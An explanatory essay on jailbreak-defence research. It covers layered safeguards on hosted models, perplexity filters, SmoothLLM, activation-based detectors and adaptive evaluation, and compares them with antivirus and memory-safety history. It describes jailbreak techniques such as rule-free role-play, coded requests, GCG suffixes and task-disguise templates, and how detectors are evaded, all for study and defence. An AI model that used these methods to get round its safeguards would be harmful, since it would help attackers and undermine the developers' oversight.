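# Durable and Perishable Contributions of Jailbreak-Defence Research

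## Background: safeguards on hosted models and the question of what will last

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a model that normally refuses to explain how to break into a company's network will explain it if given the right prompt. Business Standard's *Explained* lists some common forms: a user may cast the model as a fictional character who has no rules, hide the request in coded language or odd spellings, fill the conversation with invented examples of an assistant complying, or start with innocent questions and move gradually towards the forbidden one.

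Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, from training a model to refuse harmful requests to banning users who abuse it. They work best on hosted, or closed, models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and then remove the safeguards.

Research on jailbreak defence has mostly responded to the attacks and models of the moment, which raises the question of how much of it will still be useful later. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, asked in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) whether the first models able to cause serious large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to fairly simple jailbreaks, and thought the answer far from obvious. Model capabilities have since advanced quickly. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security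 Institute, a government body that tests leading models, announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the newer of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours and no human help. The institute ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting in attacks. Those safeguards are most of what prevents an ordinary user from using a model that strong to carry out an attack.

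### Single answers and universal jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks produce only one toxic or forbidden reply. Security researchers worry about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) likens it to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems with their owners' consent to find weaknesses.

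Testers differ on what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. For its timed tests, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) requires answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This matters because a jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task, leaving the attacker with answers of little use.

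Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they expect serious misuse to take many turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, argues that real help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every turn has to work to find each one, and the model's performance suffers along the way. OpenAI similarly assumes that an attacker seeking biological weapons would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

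### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with no laboratory credentials asks GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, to help fix a failing experiment on a dangerous respiratory virus.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which OpenAI teaches the model to decline such requests. On the company's test of severe biological prompts, the model avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time with no other safeguard running. On a fixed set of jailbreaks aimed at severe biological content, the same model resisted only 10.3% of the time, according to figures OpenAI later published in the GPT-6 system card. The two tests use different prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the gap shows why OpenAI does not rely on the model alone.

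The next layer is an input classifier, a separate model that labels the prompt as allowed or not allowed. Developers often train such classifiers on examples generated from written rules. OpenAI uses two classifiers in sequence. A fast one checks whether the conversation is related to biology or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the content using a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks anything in the high-risk part.

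An output classifier does the same for the answer. Sol also has activation probes, small classifiers that monitor the values computed inside the model (its activations) instead of its text. When the pattern of activations suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue.

Layers of safeguards add less protection when they miss the same cases. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI reports that its monitors caught 87.7% of bad biological prompts, 89.7% of bad answers and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures are 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" means that at least one check caught the conversation, two checks with unrelated misses should have caught about 95% in cybersecurity. Together they caught barely more than the output check did alone, so they seem to miss many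 of the same cases. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the layers will not fail together.

If the answer gets through anyway, the conversation remains on record. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human one. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply to a programme for vetted researchers, or suspend or ban the account. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is also more conservative with accounts it judges to be higher-risk. This last layer can be slow because it looks for patterns, such as thirty attempts around the same pathogen, rather than a single successful jailbreak that may look like noise.

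### What hosting gives the defender, and for how long

Every safeguard in that sequence after refusal training depends on the request running on the developer's machines. There the developer keeps logs, can update a classifier for every user at once when somebody reports a new jailbreak, and can close an account. The developer loses these controls over copies of a model once it releases the weights. The AI Security Institute explains that cheap, basic techniques remove the trained refusals, users can switch off the monitoring models, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones. One safeguard that may still work after release is leaving harmful material out of the training data, but the evidence is early, and the institute considers it unclear how precisely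 it can work.

Research on hosted safeguards depends on the most capable models staying closed. That could change if a leading developer published its model's weights, someone stole them, or the makers of open-weight models caught up. In any of these cases, classifiers, logs and bans would do nothing to prevent misuse of the model concerned. Work that doesn't depend on hosting the model would still be useful, such as measuring how much a model helps an attacker, learning who is trying to misuse AI and how, and filtering training data.

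Even while the condition holds, it protects less than it may seem to, because any particular capability can reach open-weight models while the frontier stays closed. The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute therefore describes the benefit of strong safeguards as a delay, an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can cheaply use it. Defenders can spend that time repairing software or preparing public institutions. A safeguard that holds for half a year is worthwhile if somebody uses the time, but its makers have to do the work again for the next model, which makes whatever carries over especially valuable.

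### Four questions about what carries over

A contribution to defence research is durable if it keeps its value when attacks, models, harm domains and attackers change, and perishable if it does not. Four questions help distinguish the two.

1. Does it survive an attacker who knows it? An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence and adjusts to it. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards running. After further fixes it solved none. The zero belongs to that one attack, and it leaves open what someone who had studied the fixes could build.

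2. Does it survive a new model generation? The activation probes on GPT-5.6 do not, at least as finished objects: activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the probes for each model separately. A text classifier can age too. The AI Security Institute points out that an attacker may converse with a strong model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not understand.

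3. Does it survive a new harm domain? Davies describes a model that took his team around five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and around ten minutes on other harmful ones. The developer had put dedicated work into biology, and the protection stayed there.

4. Does it survive a more capable attacker? The attacker might have more money or skill, or better software. In the scene that opens The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's staff ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax, get a refusal, and then set an algorithm to fire thousands of prompts at it until it gives way. A defence that counts on the attacker getting tired has no answer to that.

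Few contributions pass all four, and the result depends heavily on what counts as the contribution. A filter or a set of test prompts is an artefact. The method behind it, the people who have learned a skill, and any institution that keeps them together can outlast it. OpenAI must retrain its probes for every model, but it can reuse the training procedure. Several of its outside testers have worked on launch after launch, bringing their techniques and their knowledge of the company's safeguards with them. An artefact can also outlast the method used with it. A carefully written list of what a model should never help with might well remain useful after the technique that turned it into a classifier has fallen out of use.

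### How long a jailbreak takes

The best-known measure of progress is how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The experts broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took them over 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Davies credits the roughly fortyfold difference mainly to companies' work on classifiers and extra training, and much less to the models being smarter. His team had nevertheless broken every model it had tried.

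These are two data points, and Davies himself calls expert time a pretty rough metric. It depends on who is attacking and what they are allowed to see, and it is less informative once software searches for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In May 2026 The Star reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Two months later OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The testers had help that no real attacker would get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute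 expected to find similar ones. Biology jailbreaks had also taken hours of expert work in 2025, so these figures do not show the fortyfold gain repeating, though the differences in domain and access make any trend doubtful.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted OpenAI's own fixed set of severe biological jailbreaks 98.2% of the time, up from 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large one-generation improvement came from the model itself. But the jailbreaks in a fixed set don't change in response to the defence, so the result is much better evidence about known attacks than about attackers who adapt.

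The same distinction explains two seemingly contradictory findings about GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026 FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. It found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. The institute had broken GPT-5.6 that same summer with its own attacks. OpenAI's defences withstood the published techniques but not new ones invented by a skilled team. Published techniques were still enough to break Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, where the same search found working universal jailbreaks for about $278 and $58 respectively.

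## Defences aimed at particular attacks

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that writes jailbreaks automatically. It searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. The resulting suffix looks like gibberish. Suffixes computed on small open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much defence research has started from this one attack.

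Attack-specific defences recognise or disrupt the form of a known attack. GCG suffixes are a natural target because they are very improbable text, stop working when a few characters change, and leave a trace in the model's activations. Researchers have built a defence on each of these traits.

### Perplexity filters

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is by that standard. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it for a prompt x of t tokens as

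PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a prompt probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 0.001 to the power −1/4, or about 5.6. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 1,000. Nearly 90% of the GCG suffixes that Alon and Kamfonas generated scored above 1,000.

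A perplexity filter computes a prompt's perplexity with a language model and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a common test list of harmful requests. Every unaltered request on that list therefore passed the filter, leaving the model to refuse it. A second version scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that a long fluent request could not offset the high perplexity of a short suffix. Across five small chat models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one.

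Jain and colleagues then attacked their own filter by making GCG search for fluent suffixes. Nearly all of these passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and pushing harder for fluency stopped the attack from working. The researchers attributed this to the weakness of existing programs for optimising text, and left open whether better ones would be developed.

The filter also blocks harmless prompts. On ordinary instructions, the plain version flagged about 6% of prompts and the windowed version about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates untenable for a filter that rejects whatever it flags. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as text that naturally has high perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2, an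 early OpenAI model, assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". The typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does, enough to put a harmless sentence over the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best in Alon and Kamfonas's tests.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false positives by adding the prompt's length as a second measure, since prompts with a suffix are long and many of the odd harmless ones are short. Their two-number classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in its test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. That sample is small, but the result is expected from the formula, since a fluent request scores as fluent whatever it asks for. Later refinements, such as the one in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, look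 for suspicious tokens one by one, but they still measure predictability.

### Random changes and a majority vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of GCG's adversarial suffixes. It makes N copies of a prompt and randomly alters q% of the characters in each. It then runs the model on every copy, has a judge label each response as jailbroken or not, and returns a response with the majority label. Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. Swapping random characters reduced that to 13.9% with two copies, which requires one extra query, and to below 1% with more than six.

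Under the voting rule, the system returns a harmful answer if most copies produce one, even though its own judge has just labelled that answer harmful. The protection therefore comes entirely from the random typos breaking the attack.

*SmoothLLM* also offers a mathematical guarantee, which rests on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix "k-unstable" if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change, and works otherwise. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and suffix, one can calculate α, the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence then succeeds with probability

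Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

which is the chance that at least half the copies come out harmless. With ten copies and α = 0.8, it is over 99%. With α = 0.3 it falls to about 15%, worse than the 30% that a single altered copy would have given. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

SmoothLLM adds typos to a prompt and depends on them to break the attack, but a typo does little to a request in ordinary English. PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rephrasing a request until another complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

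The assumption doesn't quite hold for GCG either. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured how often attacks on two small models still worked as more of the suffix changed. Success fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 puts success at about 10% after ten changed characters and levels off at around 4%. They propose a weaker condition, under which an attack with k or more changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. The resulting guarantee is more realistic but narrow, because it depends on an ε estimated from a particular attack on a particular model and assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

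### Detecting jailbreaks in the model's activations

JBShield checks the model's internal activations, so disguising a prompt's text does not automatically defeat it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) explains that it compares the activations at a prompt's last token with two directions, which are patterns of activation that distinguish one group of prompts from another. The "toxic" direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreak prompts from the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. The defender finds both directions from small sets of examples, using the layers where the groups differ most.

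JBShield flags a new prompt only if it scores above a threshold on both directions, so a prompt with a low score on either one escapes detection. Each family of attacks also has its own jailbreak direction, so the defender has to know what kind of attack to expect.

JBShield reported that GCG-type attacks on Llama 3 8B never succeeded, but Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack beat its detector 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the strongest setting.

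They then rebuilt the defence as Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It draws on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's activations governs refusal, and that GCG suffixes work by suppressing it. RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives a "fingerprint" of fifteen numbers. The defender collects fingerprints from plain harmless and plain harmful prompts. RTV then flags any prompt whose fingerprint is far from both groups, using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers normally vary together.

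RTV can be calibrated without examples of jailbreaks, which is an advance over JBShield. An attacker must also suppress refusal while keeping all fifteen numbers looking normal, and these goals conflict. In Derya and Sunar's tests, RTV ranked an attack prompt as more suspicious than a legitimate one about 99% of the time. The best attack they could design with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

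RTV is still closely tied to the attack it was designed to stop. Derya and Sunar describe the refusal fingerprint as an "attack-specific signal", and they tested RTV against GCG-type attacks. A role-play prompt written by a person might not leave the same fingerprint. Derya and Sunar also cite Bailey and colleagues, who evaded Mahalanobis detectors running on raw activations, and they present RTV's advantage over such detectors as a hypothesis.

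### By-products and harm

All three original designs rely on a by-product of the attack: odd text for the perplexity filter, fragile text for SmoothLLM, and the trace of a known attack family for JBShield. JBShield comes closest to detecting harm, because it also uses a toxic direction, but it acts on that signal only when the attack trace is present too. An attacker who finds a jailbreak without the by-product gets the same harmful answer undetected. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and reorganise the information needed to express it.

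Judged by the four questions in the previous section, these defences fail mainly on the one about attackers who know the defence. A perplexity filter works the same way for a request about explosives as for one about viruses, so it needs no change for a new harm domain, and it can sit in front of any new model. With RTV and JBShield, as with OpenAI's activation probes, only the procedure carries over to a new model.

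Meanwhile, the original attack has become much less effective on newer models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 attacks on six models of different ages. Given 15 attempts per request, GCG suffixes broke Vicuna on every request. They succeeded on 15% of requests to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4, where asking without a jailbreak worked 5% of the time. The old prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules succeeded on 0% or 1% of requests to both newer models. But the best template for disguising a request as another task succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4. A defence tuned to gibberish would therefore protect these two models only against an attack that already rarely works on them.

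### When attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

Looking for harm directly does not solve the problem if the defence never changes. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that reads for harmful content, and SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a stored collection. The model behind them was DeepSeek V4 Flash. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 brought the attack success rate from 26% down to 3%, and on a fixed set of jailbreaks to 8%. Two adaptive attacks, which revise their prompts after every failure, did far better:

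| Defence on DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 17.8% | 7.8% |

The last row is Le and colleagues' own system. When an attack succeeds, a judge model diagnoses the failure, and the system writes a general rule that it can add to the model's instructions next time. It therefore learns only from attacks that have already succeeded and that the judge detects. Its advantage is also smaller on a model that is harder to attack. On Kimi K3, X-Teaming succeeded 28% of the time with no defence, 14% with SafeHarbor and 10.5% with the self-updating system. Changing the model can matter more than adding a guard. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98% of the time against undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash, but 19% against undefended Kimi K3.

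The other obvious remedy is to combine defences. Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and together, against five attacks from different families. A perplexity filter alone reduced attack success by 19.2% on average, while a standard measure of answer quality fell by 8.9%. The most secure combination they recommended used five guard models and a step that modifies the prompt. It reduced attack success by 97.4%, but quality fell by 9.2% and responses took about two seconds longer. The combination remained effective on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but rejected around 8% of a set of harmless prompts written to be borderline.

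None of the recommended combinations included the perplexity filter, which contributed little once a system had guards that checked the content. Adding it to three good input guards increased the reduction in attack success from 94.2% to 95.4%, but also increased the loss of quality from 9.9% to 11.5%.

*DoubtProbe* combines two checks that should fail on different prompts. The first turns the request into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and looks for anything important that is missing, because a harmful goal scattered through code is often lost in the process. The second judges the original request directly. The success rate fell from 15.2% to 0.1% for attacks that hide requests in code, and from 29.3% to 10.0% on JailbreakBench, a more general benchmark. On two sets of harmless prompts, the system wrongly blocked about 2%. The first check still depends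 on how a request is packaged, though it covers a more general kind of packaging than gibberish.

These results are good evidence that combined defences stop more known attacks than single defences. As with OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, they are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may have missed attacks aimed at specific defences. They also left out multi-turn conversations.

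### The case for patches

A perishable defence can still be worth having for a while. Like an antivirus signature, a patch stops people who reuse published attacks. Zou and colleagues' code was public, and Alon and Kamfonas tested its default version because they reasoned that some attackers would have only modest computing power. Few people who download a jailbreak program can redesign it when it stops working, and public techniques still work on some leading models.

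Patches also restrict the attacker's options. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a "de facto constraint" on attacks, because perplexity filters had become so well established. Fluent jailbreaks are harder to find. A filter that is too crude to block prompts can still help to sort them. Jain and colleagues suggest sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences, or using them as one sign among several that an account belongs to a malicious user. A false positive then leads to extra checking rather than a refusal.

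The claim that these defences need little compute should be qualified. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 to stop it. But the attacker can reuse a suffix after a single search, whereas SmoothLLM needs extra queries for every request. At 20 copies per prompt, its extra queries outnumber the attack's after about 13,500 requests, nearly all of them innocent. The attacker can also run the search on a small open-weight model, while the defender's extra queries go to the expensive hosted one. SmoothLLM also lowers the quality of the model's answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

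A patch against a particular attack is easiest to justify when it takes a few days to build, runs on a small model and feeds into a wider system. It is much harder to justify when it takes a research team a year, or when a developer counts it as protection against skilled attackers.

### The norm of adaptive evaluation

Researchers had already seen much the same pattern with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Many early defences tried to detect such images or clean them up before classification. Jain and colleagues recount that the detectors failed even when attackers could not see their internals. The cleaning methods often seemed effective only because they stalled the program searching for the attack, as Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Attackers succeeded once they modified the search. In 2020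 Tramèr and colleagues were still breaking published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

Few people now need the defences from that period. Its lasting contribution was the rule that researchers have to test a defence with adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model researchers largely forgot this rule and tested defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or with a generic program such as GCG that they had not adjusted to the defence. By Nasr and colleagues' account, practice had become worse than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

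Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker to assume when testing a defence. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget, since attacks on text need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. They also thought it too strict to assume that attackers fully know a commercial system's defence, since users cannot inspect its filters. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power and knows the defence's design. They would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs could overcome it in a day. Jain's assumptions suit a developer choosing which defences to deploy now. Nasr's are better for judging what will last, because computation gets cheaper, details of a defence leak or can be inferred by probing it, and software such as the AI Security Institute's automated jailbreak search can do work that once needed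 an expert.

Even adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, can give misleading results when the defence's inventors run them. Robey and colleagues called such attacks the "gold standard" and built one against SmoothLLM, using a simplified stand-in for the defence that GCG could optimise against. It did no better than the ordinary attack. Jain and colleagues' attack on their own filter also mostly failed. The zero success rate reported for JBShield covered attacks modified to target its two signals, but other researchers still got through about half the time. The inventors were not necessarily careless. Breaking a defence is a separate research project, and a team that has just built one has little reason to spend another six months trying to break it.

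A single successful adaptive attack therefore shows that a defence is not robust, but failed attacks are weaker evidence that it is, because the result depends on who tried, with how much computation and for how long. A paper that reports those details gives later researchers something to improve on. RTV's 7% will be stronger evidence once people who did not build RTV have tried to raise that figure. Derya and Sunar now call adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. *SmoothLLM* set out other requirements for any defence, including that it preserve the model's usefulness on harmless prompts and add little computation.

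## Signatures and structural fixes in computer security

Antivirus companies wrote patches against particular attacks decades before anyone wrote a jailbreak. A virus signature is a pattern, traditionally a sequence of bytes, that appears in a known virus and in almost no other program. The company obtains a sample of a new virus, picks out a pattern, checks that common software does not contain it, and sends the pattern to its customers. A scanner on each customer's machine then compares files against the full list of signatures.

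In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of viruses, describes a simple virus that writes 1234567 as the first line of every program it infects, so that it can recognise programs it has already infected. A defender can refuse to run any program that starts with that line, but an attacker who knows about the check can evade it by changing the marker to 123456.

A virus can change itself, which saves its writer the work of changing it by hand. Cohen sketched one that inserts random, useless statements into its code whenever it makes a copy, so the copies look different but do the same thing. Virus writers later encrypted most of the virus with a new key for each copy, and then varied the short decryption routine as well, which left no fixed run of bytes for a signature to match. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious programs in an emulator until the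 programs had decrypted themselves, and by looking for suspicious behaviour.

The system for producing and distributing signatures lasted throughout this contest, even as individual signatures expired. Companies still needed people to collect samples, analysts to take them apart and a channel for sending updates to customers' machines. When byte patterns were no longer enough, companies could use the same channel to send other kinds of detection.

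### What Cohen's proof shows

Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without error. Suppose a procedure D could correctly decide whether any given program is a virus, meaning a program that infects others with copies of itself. An attacker could write a program that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D labels it harmless, and does nothing if D labels it a virus. Either label is wrong, so D cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several related undecidable tasks, including matching malware against a set of templates.

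The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Cohen pointed out that any given virus can be caught by some scheme, though any given scheme can be evaded by some virus. The proof does not apply to a defender who tolerates mistakes, since refusing to run any program would stop every virus. Cohen considered accepting both false alarms and misses in order to catch a large number of viruses, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise argues for redefining the problem and aiming for what works in practice. The proof does not establish how many viruses a good scanner will miss or how much work it takes to evade one.

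Cohen's result does not prove jailbreak detection impossible, because it concerns what a program might do whenever it runs, whereas a chatbot's answer is a finite piece of text that the developer can inspect before sending it. The hard part is judging whether the text is harmful, and Cohen faced a version of that problem too. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, and he saw that detecting viruses by their behaviour would require someone to define legitimate use.

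### Containing flaws and removing them

Other defences target the type of flaw that an attack exploits rather than the individual attack. Many of them address memory errors. In languages such as C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory it has set aside for a piece of data, and an attacker who controls what it writes can sometimes take over the program.

Stack canaries protect the return address, which tells the program where to continue when a function finishes. The compiler places a secret random value, the canary, between the function's data and that address. An overflow that reaches the address will normally change the canary first, and the program stops if the value has changed. Attackers get past this defence by reading the canary beforehand or by overwriting something it does not protect.

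Non-executable memory prevents an attacker from sending in machine code as data and then running it, because the processor does not execute anything in regions marked as data. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code that the program already contained. Address randomisation makes this harder by loading the program's parts at unpredictable locations, though a single leaked address can be enough for an attacker to work out where the fragments are.

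Sandboxing is based on the assumption that attackers will take over some component. A browser, for example, gives very few permissions to the code that displays web pages, so an attacker who takes over that code needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

All four leave the original bug in place, whereas parameterised database queries remove it. In an SQL injection attack, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database will read as part of the command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which gives only his first name and initial, explains the fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A parameterised query sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret that text as an instruction,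 whatever it contains. This protects only the websites that adopt it. By David C's account, researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins before better defaults made them rare.

Memory-safe languages do something similar for memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects code that could misuse memory in many common ways, and a running Rust program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. The best evidence that this works comes from Android, where Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities to 24% over six years as developers moved to memory-safe languages for new code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

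A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the density of flaws is a useful check. Android's developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 per million lines. The comparison is rough, because one bug is a tiny sample and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but these problems could hardly explain such a large gap. Older protections are still useful alongside Rust. The one flaw was an overflow, and Android's hardened memory allocator would have turned it into a crash that an attacker could not exploit.

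The switch to Rust also made development easier. Google's engineers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust code spent 25% less time in review. Few jailbreak defences bring a similar benefit. Most slow the system down or make it refuse some harmless requests, so developers have a continuing reason to weaken them.

### How long undisclosed flaws survive

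Containment looks less impressive from the attacker's side. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no public fix. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that develops such exploits.

On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. The group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once it had an exploitable flaw. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted whether a flaw would last, although they had too few disclosed flaws to rule one out.

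They reported that mitigations such as sandboxing and EMET, a Microsoft toolkit that makes flaws harder to exploit, eliminated the flaws that were easier to find but were not seen as "an impossible hurdle". Antivirus software was generally not a hurdle, and the group had seven exploits for antivirus products themselves. The mitigations had raised attackers' costs, but the group concluded that any serious attacker could still get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

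The data come from a single supplier, and some exploits that Ablon and Bogart counted as undiscovered may have been known to other groups that did not disclose them. Still, the low rate of rediscovery is a reason for caution when judging a model by its published jailbreaks, since skilled attackers may hold a largely different set.

The lifespan probably does not carry over to jailbreaks. Old software can stay in use for many years, and its maker usually cannot see when somebody exploits it. Developers replace hosted models within months. They can also log every prompt, so each use of a private jailbreak risks exposing it. A jailbreak that works on one model after another could last longer. Ablon and Bogart also advise defenders to assume that some attacks will succeed and to design the system to limit the damage, and this advice transfers more easily.

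### Where the analogy fails

Parameterised queries work because a database has a formal grammar that determines what counts as a command. Memory safety works because the rules of a programming language determine which parts of memory code may touch. A compiler can check code against those rules without knowing what the program is for.

A language model has no such boundary. As David C puts it, there is no "data" or "instructions" inside the model, only the next token. A jailbreak is written in the same ordinary language as every other request, and the model processes it the same way.

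"Harmful" also has no formal definition. An explanation of how a virus adapts to mammals might help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and the text could be identical in both cases. Developers can write policies about what to allow, but people have to interpret them, and attackers can work in the grey areas. The properties a machine can measure exactly, such as the perplexity that some filters check, tend to be something other than harm. Developers of a defence that judges content can therefore report its error rates on test cases, but they cannot offer the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

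Antivirus is the closer parallel to jailbreak defence, since both have to separate malicious from legitimate uses of the same abilities. A structural defence against misuse has to act on something easier to define than malicious use, such as what a model has learned or what a given user is allowed to do with it.

### Separating trusted from untrusted input

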